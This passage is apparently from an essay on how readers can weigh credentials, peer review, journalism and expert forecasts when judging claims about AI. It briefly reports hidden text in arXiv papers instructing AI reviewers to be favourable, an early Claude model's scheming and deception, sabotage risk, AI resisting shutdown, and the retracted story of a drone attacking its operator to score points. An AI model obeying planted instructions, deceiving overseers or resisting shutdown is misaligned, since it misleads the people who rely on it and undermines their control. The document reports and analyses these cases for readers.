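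Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews, and perhaps judge the papers too. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) reports that the share of ICLR reviews its detector classified as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. The true share is unknown, and estimates vary by detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One, from the company Pangram, classified 24% of the reviews as entirely AI-written, and the other classified 5% that way. Both classified more than half as written or polished by AI.

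Scores from AI-written reviews also match the conference's decisions less closely than scores from human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) covers 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both kinds of review. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score would rank the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human reviewers were better judges of soundness, because the senior researchers who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have ignored those that seemed AI-written.

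Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-assisted reviews at an earlier ICLR gave higher scores and helped borderline papers get in. Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' use of AI. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv papers with hidden text instructing AI systems to review them favourably.

*APRES* (2026) found in tests that AI reviewers agree with each other more than human reviewers do. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Copies of one model probably also share blind spots, so a second copy's approval adds little to the first's, just as a follower's approval adds little to the guru's in Goldman's example.

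### A Nobel laureate's name on the manuscript

The same credentials can influence both reviewers and lay readers. In an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), the editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review one paper. Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name. The table covers the 313 who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any name.

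| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |

These effects are much larger than those most credentials had on lay readers. If an editor let a paper continue only when neither of two independent reviewers recommended rejection, these rates would give it a 60% chance of surviving under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although the data were identical.

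A reviewer could defend relying on a laureate's name as evidence, since a laureate's papers may well be better on average. But readers can already see the name, and they expect the review to tell them something more. If the reviewers relied on the name too, a reader who counts both the famous author and the journal's approval is counting the name twice.

Huber and colleagues used only one paper, in finance, and few authors are as eminent as Smith, so the effect on a typical AI paper is probably smaller. The main AI conferences also hide authors' names from reviewers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 71 computer-science conferences, suggests that this helps, because newcomers to a conference published less where reviewers could see names. But authors often post a paper on arXiv before or during review, so a reviewer may already have seen a famous team's preprint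 on social media and know who wrote it.

### Whether review improves papers and stops the worst

A defender of peer review could reply that the process is worthwhile because it improves papers and keeps out the worst, and that ranking good papers was never its main purpose.

There is modest evidence that preprints improve before publication. In 2020, Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues compared 56 biology preprints with their published versions and found that the published versions included about five percentage points more of the details on a reporting checklist. In 2022, Liam Brierley and colleagues examined about 180 preprints from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract had changed by publication in 17% of papers about COVID-19 and 7% of the others, and most of the changes did not alter the main message. Martin Klein and colleagues had earlier found that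 the text of arXiv preprints generally changed very little before publication.

These comparisons could understate what review achieves, because they leave out preprints that no journal ever published, and because authors who expect a review may take more care from the start. But a paper that doesn't change during review may still be wrong. Soderberg and colleagues note in their summary of earlier research that reviewers catch only a small proportion of major mistakes. In a test published by Sara Schroter and colleagues in 2008, about 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of spotting an error, at least one would spot it 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually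 hard for the others too.

The claim about the worst papers has better support. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations of the papers from 2014. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with later citations, but among rejected papers, those with lower scores tended to receive fewer. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of influence, not of soundness, and scores are bound to predict less among accepted papers because those papers' scores span a narrow range. In Arbuzov's simulation of ICLR 2027, 22% of accepted papers come from the bottom half of submissions, which is poor but much better than the 50% expected by chance.

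However, many rejected papers later appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the roughly 1,260 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to a later outlet. The imaginary venue described earlier accepts 60% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones. If authors try up to four such venues without changing the paper, at least one will accept about 97% of sound papers and 76% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio for "a peer-reviewed paper" at an unnamed venue is then below 1.3, compared with 2 for acceptance from a single submission.

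The reply is therefore partly right. Peer review deserves some trust as a filter for experiments on AI models, because reviewers can often see from the paper that a design is incompetent. It offers less protection against a hidden error in a paper that looks competent, and even less against a mistaken forecast of AI takeover.

### Prestigious journals and replication

Replication is a more direct test of soundness. In a 2018 study, Camerer and colleagues repeated, usually with far more participants, 21 social-science experiments that Nature and Science had published between 2010 and 2015. Thirteen (62%) gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects across all 21 averaged about half their original size.

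Camerer's team also let other researchers bet on which results would replicate. The bettors expected about 63% to replicate and were good at predicting which ones would. Specialists could therefore see signs of weakness that the journals had missed or had considered less important than an interesting result.

It isn't clear that less famous journals do worse. A similar project found that 11 of 18 experiments from two leading economics journals held up, almost the same rate as for Nature and Science, while another found 36% for three psychology journals. The projects covered different subjects and selected studies differently, so the gap can't show how much prestige matters. Measuring that would require comparing Nature or Science with ordinary journals in the same field, using the same method to choose studies.

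The most relevant evidence for machine learning comes from Edward Raff, who reported in 2019 that he had tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Papers that were easy to read and gave full technical settings were reproduced more often, while the type of venue made no detectable difference. Raff tested whether methods worked as described, so his results apply more to claims such as emergent misalignment than to forecasts.

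### What journalists look for

Reporters choose from what moderators and reviewers let through. In *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* (2023), Julia Bottesini and colleagues tested which features of a study influence journalists. They asked 181 science journalists, most of them in the United States, to rate the trustworthiness and newsworthiness of invented psychology studies from short descriptions. The descriptions varied in sample size, how well the sample represented the population, the strength of the statistical result and the prestige of the researcher's university.

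Only the number of participants had a clear effect. Larger samples raised both ratings by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. University prestige had no effect, as in the surveys of Russian students. The results for the other two features were inconclusive.

This is encouraging, because a larger sample generally makes a psychology finding more reliable. But the participants may be more careful than most reporters. According to *How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?* from The Journalist's Resource, they came from the professional network of Christie Aschwanden, a journalist who has written extensively about findings that fail to replicate. When asked what they normally consider, many mentioned peer review or the journal's prestige, which the experiment had not varied. Ely also writes in *When prestige trumps quality in science reporting*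 that journal reputation and citation-based rankings often influence what reporters cover.

*Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* reports a newer experiment in which 413 journalists, editors, journalism teachers and students read summaries of real social-psychology studies. They were more interested in covering studies that had replicated than those that had not, even when the summary left out the results.

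Actual coverage shows the opposite pattern. In 2023 Wu Youyou and colleagues used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely more than 14,000 psychology papers were to replicate, and papers with more media coverage had lower estimates. Both findings could be right, because researchers chose which studies the journalists saw in the experiment, whereas journalists in a newsroom start from press releases and surprising results. If they pick the better studies from an unusually surprising pool, those studies may still be worse than average.

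Checking sample size works poorly for claims about AI risk. A test of an AI agent may involve thousands of runs, but if they all use one artificial scenario, they show little about how the agent behaves elsewhere. A forecast of AI takeover has no sample to check. Reporters can still ask an outside expert, as many of Bottesini's participants recommended. This helps with an experiment, but on takeover the answer may depend on whether the reporter calls Hinton or LeCun.

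### How hosts and organisers choose speakers

Nobody publishes acceptance rates for podcasts, so most of the evidence about how hosts choose guests comes from reporting. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that some guests were paying as much as $50,000 to appear on popular shows. Payment is probably rare on serious programmes about AI, but a listener usually can't tell whether the host invited a guest on merit, as a favour or for money.

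In December 2024 the BBC examined 15 health episodes of The Diary of a CEO, one of the most popular podcasts in Britain, and found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode that contradicted scientific evidence. The production company replied that the show was an open-minded conversation with people chosen for their distinguished careers or significant life experiences. By that description, the producers select speakers for their standing and let them decide what to claim. Hinton, who has appeared on the show to warn about AI, no doubt meets its standard for a distinguished career, but his appearance doesn't mean anyone checked the probability of extinction before the episode came out.

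In 2023 Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution searched more than 36,000 episodes of 79 political podcasts for claims that fact-checkers had rejected. About 70% of the shows had repeated at least one. The search covered hundreds of episodes per show on average, so even a show that rarely repeated false claims could be counted. A similar search would miss most claims about AI takeover because fact-checkers can't settle them.

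Some hosts do better, as Patel did when he pressed Christiano for a number. An informed host can be a check on a weak argument, but only if they notice the weakness during the conversation or edit the recording afterwards.

Organisers of talks also tend to check the person. After several talks with dubious science, the conference organisation TED wrote in 2012 to the volunteers who run its local TEDx events, telling them to investigate speakers before booking them and to refuse pseudoscience. The Hinton Lectures have a nominating committee of AI specialists, which should be good at excluding people who don't understand the technology. But its members choose a lecturer for a series on AI safety, so they have a reason to prefer someone who thinks the subject is urgent. If they would have invited Christiano whether or not takeover is likely, the invitation is some evidence of Christiano's expertise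 but almost no evidence that the forecast is right.

### Outside review of company reports

AI companies issue safety reports, often called system cards, with new models. Outside testers contribute to some of these reports, on terms that vary by model. The testers are usually specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, or government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Outside evaluators' findings can be unwelcome to developers. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed the problem before release. Disclosing the warning went against the company's interest, but the claim about the fix served it.

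Testers don't always control what they publish. In August 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose catastrophic risks of the kinds METR had examined. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR might well have reached the same conclusion without that condition, but the published conclusion is weaker evidence if OpenAI would have blocked a worse one.

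Something closer to peer review happened later that year, when Anthropic asked METR to assess its report on whether Claude models might sabotage the company's work. METR published its review, which agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. Readers could therefore see both the argument and an informed objection, as they can at most conferences but rarely in newspapers or on podcasts. METR still depended on Anthropic for much of the underlying information.

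The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, asks companies that sign it to arrange independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These evaluations are most useful to readers when the company names the testers, describes what they could examine and says who approved their conclusions. If a company writes only that outside experts tested its model, readers can't tell whether those experts were free to publish a different verdict.

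## Forecasting records of credentialed experts on AI

Podcast hosts and organisers of talks choose speakers largely for their standing, which serves listeners well if eminent people make better forecasts about AI. Goldman considered track records potentially the best evidence of expertise, and since 2022 researchers have collected enough dated forecasts about AI to begin checking them.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

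The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or long-term risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, these teams merged into mixed teams, and finally each mixed team read another's reasoning. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

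The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

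Some of that gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19% of superforecasters). One reader of the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to the idea of AI catastrophe.

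The wording of the question could matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading each other. Some later blamed slow comment threads and anonymous team-mates. A more basic problem was that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so they had few near-term events to argue over. In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters,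 which again suggests that a reader's view of AI risk could depend heavily on which kind of credential they trust.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

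Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
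| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Together, these four results favour the experts by perhaps two to four times. They are closer to a single surprise than to four independent tests, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have got all four wrong. If the tests were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

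The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly.

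Experts and superforecasters both did better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the tournament's third percentile. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which gave the formulas an advantage.

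Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two groups. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to around the 84th percentile. A survey's median is therefore probably a better guide for a lay reader than one famous expert's forecast, since that expert may be anywhere in the distribution.

### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

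Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk from AI or anything else. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the forecasts of the most accurate quarter of participants don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe. This is only weak evidence for the lower figures because, as with reciprocal scoring, the whole group could be wrong.

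A later survey found a similar lack of connection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the 2025 AI forecasts of 421 people, mostly followers of the AI Digest website. The half who expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Three-quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

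This worried and mostly junior group predicted benchmark scores well. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. It overestimated progress on one coding test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Its forecasts of AI's effects in the world were much less accurate. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast of $16 billion. The share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem was about 0.6%, compared with a forecast of 2%.

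Good benchmark forecasts therefore don't guarantee good forecasts of what people will buy or worry about, let alone of a loss of human control.

### When AI will do a day's work

Newer forecasts come from the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts make forecasts every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

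In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's "time horizon". METR measures how long software tasks take people, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with an eight-hour horizon at 80% succeeds about four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The table gives results from that survey, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

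| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for an eight-hour horizon at 80% | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share who expect AI to benefit the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters, who in 2022 had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had, now expected faster progress than the experts did. On a ten-level scale of how much AI would affect society by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average by 0.39 levels, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Willingness to revise is a useful sign in a forecaster, but the superforecasters' larger revision could also be because their earlier forecasts had been further off.

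Even the superforecasters' near-term forecasts were soon out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year.

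The forecasts for eight hours also now look much too late. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in early May would have reached eight hours by late October 2026. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years for the horizon to reach eight hours only in mid-2030.

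Progress does not seem to have slowed like that. In a September assessment, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit that summary, and the conclusion suits the company.

A strong track record did not always prevent the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

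Experts may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives earlier LEAP medians for when AI would beat a 2024 baseline of superforecasters on a standard test. The superforecasters expected this by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters. Matching them is a lower bar than beating them, and de Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but even the 2028 forecast may prove too late.

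### A benchmark that is hard to read

These horizons have become difficult to measure. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the tasks were becoming too easy for the set to distinguish the best models from one another. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is getting harder to measure as it continues.

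The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A reported horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes could therefore really be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, so a tenfold increase doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

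The bigger dispute is about what the tasks represent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. In METR's newer tests, models also showed weaker judgement than coding skill. When METR asked models to design evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The experts' date of 2030 could still turn out about right if "a day's work" means messy work inside a company, but LEAP asked about METR's benchmark.

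Some people have also overestimated AI progress. AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025, included a curve of accelerating progress. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read that curve as an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The actual horizon was still 1.5 hours the following April, so the curve was too high by a factor of at least 2.7.

Famous people's predictions have tended to overestimate AI progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. In the other four, Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman predicted that AI would do more, or do it sooner, than it did. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most publicized predictions, but those are also the ones lay readers hear most often. These readers could easily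 conclude that experts exaggerate AI progress, even though the median experts in these surveys have mostly underestimated it.

### What AI experts know about safety

Forecasting how fast AI will improve and judging whether people can control it require different knowledge. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most were academics who had published at NeurIPS. Field asked how well they knew technical terms and how much they agreed with statements about AI risk.

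Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek certain other things, such as its own survival. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Among academics, 30% knew no more than the name of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

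People who knew the safety terms less well tended to be less worried. Knowledge of instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The groups also differed sharply by profession. The table shows average agreement from 1 to 5.

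| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. A researcher who has never read the self-preservation argument, which explains why a system could resist being switched off, may think that an off switch solves the problem, and might worry more after reading the argument. If this is right, lay readers should give less weight to reassurance from AI experts who haven't studied the question.

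The opposite explanation is that worry comes first. People who fear AI read about safety, learn its vocabulary and sometimes make a career of it, while people who find the fear silly don't. If so, teaching skeptics the vocabulary would not necessarily make them worry. Similarly, theologians know the arguments for God's existence better than most people and are more likely to accept them, partly because believers are more likely to become theologians.

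Field's survey included a small test of the first explanation, that unfamiliarity causes complacency. Participants read one of four short passages (three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI) and then rated the statements again. Their views hardly changed. This is slight evidence against the explanation, but five minutes of reading does little to familiarize someone with a field.

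The correlation is also so weak that a few people could have produced most of it. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If they averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.2, that difference and their much greater concern would create a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants.

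About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey. A better test would be to teach safety arguments to a randomly chosen half of the students on a machine-learning course, then compare the two halves' views a year later.

Whichever explanation is right, the label "AI expert" covers people who know different things. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than other participants about some standard machine-learning concepts. A journalist asking whether a model's training method works might do better to call an academic, but one asking about loss of control should find out whether that academic has studied it. Most of the participants who had not specialised in safety still thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

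Profession seems to matter less for forecasts of how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists.

### If the public had believed the experts

The public expects AI to develop more slowly and do less good than experts expect. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* found experts far more likely than the public to predict a positive effect on jobs and the economy, though few in either group expected AI to be good for elections or the news. In LEAP, 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, while about two-thirds of each group expected it to harm relationships.

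If the public deferred more to experts, it would therefore expect faster progress and be more optimistic about its effects. Expecting faster progress would probably have made the public more accurate so far. A person who replaced the public's forecast for an eight-hour horizon, 2037, with the experts' 2030 would have been closer to the likely date but still years too late. A person who deferred to experts in 2022 would have put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at less than one in ten. A survey that measured the public's calibration by its agreement with experts would have given both forecasts a perfect score.

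The public has less reason to adopt the experts' optimism, because nobody has scored it for accuracy. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the public was indifferent to the dates experts forecast, which suggests that the gap between expert and public views will not close quickly in any case.

A reader could try to correct for the experts' error by expecting everything to happen sooner than their median forecast. That would have worked on the AI benchmarks of 2022 and probably on METR's in 2026, but it would have made the climate forecasts worse. It could also overcorrect on AI if tasks that need judgement prove much harder than coding. Checking the current trend and the date of the forecast is safer, since in 2026 an estimate could be out of date within weeks.

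The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been more accurate on that question, but judging the extinction estimates, 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, will still require evidence about whether people can control such a system.

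## Cases in which a venue or a famous name carried a claim about AI

Forecasts about AI can take years to check, but some other claims fail or hold up within months, after which researchers can look back at what people trusted. Individual cases can show how a signal misled readers, but not how often this happens. Notorious failures are much easier to find than successes, because a colonel's retraction makes headlines while nobody reports that a university's working paper turned out to be sound. Errors that nobody has noticed are also missing from the record.

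### The drone that attacked its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body, held a conference on air combat at its London headquarters. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised his talk for the society two days later.

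By their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator approving each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites. Because the operator sometimes withheld approval, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to control it.

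The story of the Air Force's "rogue" AI drone took up three paragraphs near the end of a very long article, and the press missed it for several days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*, people began sharing screenshots on 31 May, and news outlets around the world reported the story the next day. Channel 4 found that Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

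The correction came almost as quickly. The Air Force denied to Insider that it had run any such simulation, and Vice had added the denial by 12:55 a.m. on 2 June. By 7:30 it had also added a statement from the society that Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and that the drone scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

Readers had good reasons to believe the original story. Hamilton's job was to test military AI, so he was speaking within his own field. The story also embarrassed the Air Force, which made it look like an admission against interest. But Hamilton was the only source, so anyone who read the story in Vice, Insider and Fox News was relying on one colonel's word rather than three independent reports.

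Specialists were more suspicious. A BBC reporter spent several hours talking to defence and AI experts for *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, and all were very sceptical. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, explained that designers include a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" if the first does something strange. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* asked why anyone would only deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making them impossible.

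The denial served the Air Force's interests, so it deserved some suspicion too. The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners had run, and concluded only that there was no evidence the incident had happened as described. Hamilton's retraction is stronger evidence than the denial, because he was the only known source for the story.

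Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That may well be right, since AI systems trained to earn points do find unintended ways of earning them. But a thought experiment, unlike a simulation, is not evidence that a drone behaved this way under certain conditions. A person who remembers the drone and forgets the correction is left believing that the simulation took place. Sandboxx thought that most people had ignored the correction, though it gave no figures.

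### MIT's name on a ransomware statistic

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper, dated 10 April, appeared in the working paper series of a cybersecurity group at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school. Two of its four authors worked there and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products.

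The 80% is 2,272 attacks divided by 2,811. The 2,272 are all the attacks recorded in 2024 for eight criminal groups that the researchers considered users of AI. They counted every attack by these groups as AI-driven, but a group that uses AI may not use it in every attack.

Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks. But a later table in the paper lists attacks by just ten groups, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The headline figure therefore seems to be eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, not of all ransomware attacks. The table's title describes all ten groups as "AI associated", and if that were right, the same method would have given 100%. A reader with a calculator and no knowledge of cybersecurity could have found this.

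Some of the examples should also have raised doubts. The paper describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both date from 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

MIT Sloan promoted the findings in an article on its website, and the trade press repeated them. Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) told readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data. Dunne, writing for the business site Mugglehead, credited the findings to MIT and reminded readers of its prestige.

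Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these groups, then publicly criticized the paper. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025) quotes Beaumont's objections that the researchers gave no evidence that the groups used AI, and that the US government reports they cited for it never mentioned AI. Beaumont also wrote that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board, that the paper did not disclose this, and that the company was using the paper to sell an AI product. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as adding that incident response companies mostly trace attacks to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

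MIT Sloan had taken the paper down by 3 November 2025, almost seven months after the paper's date. Siegel said an update was coming, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. The school also revised its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, removing references to a working paper because, according to an editor's note, the paper "is being updated following recent reviews". Someone who had believed the 80% figure would not learn from this note that the figure was unsupported.

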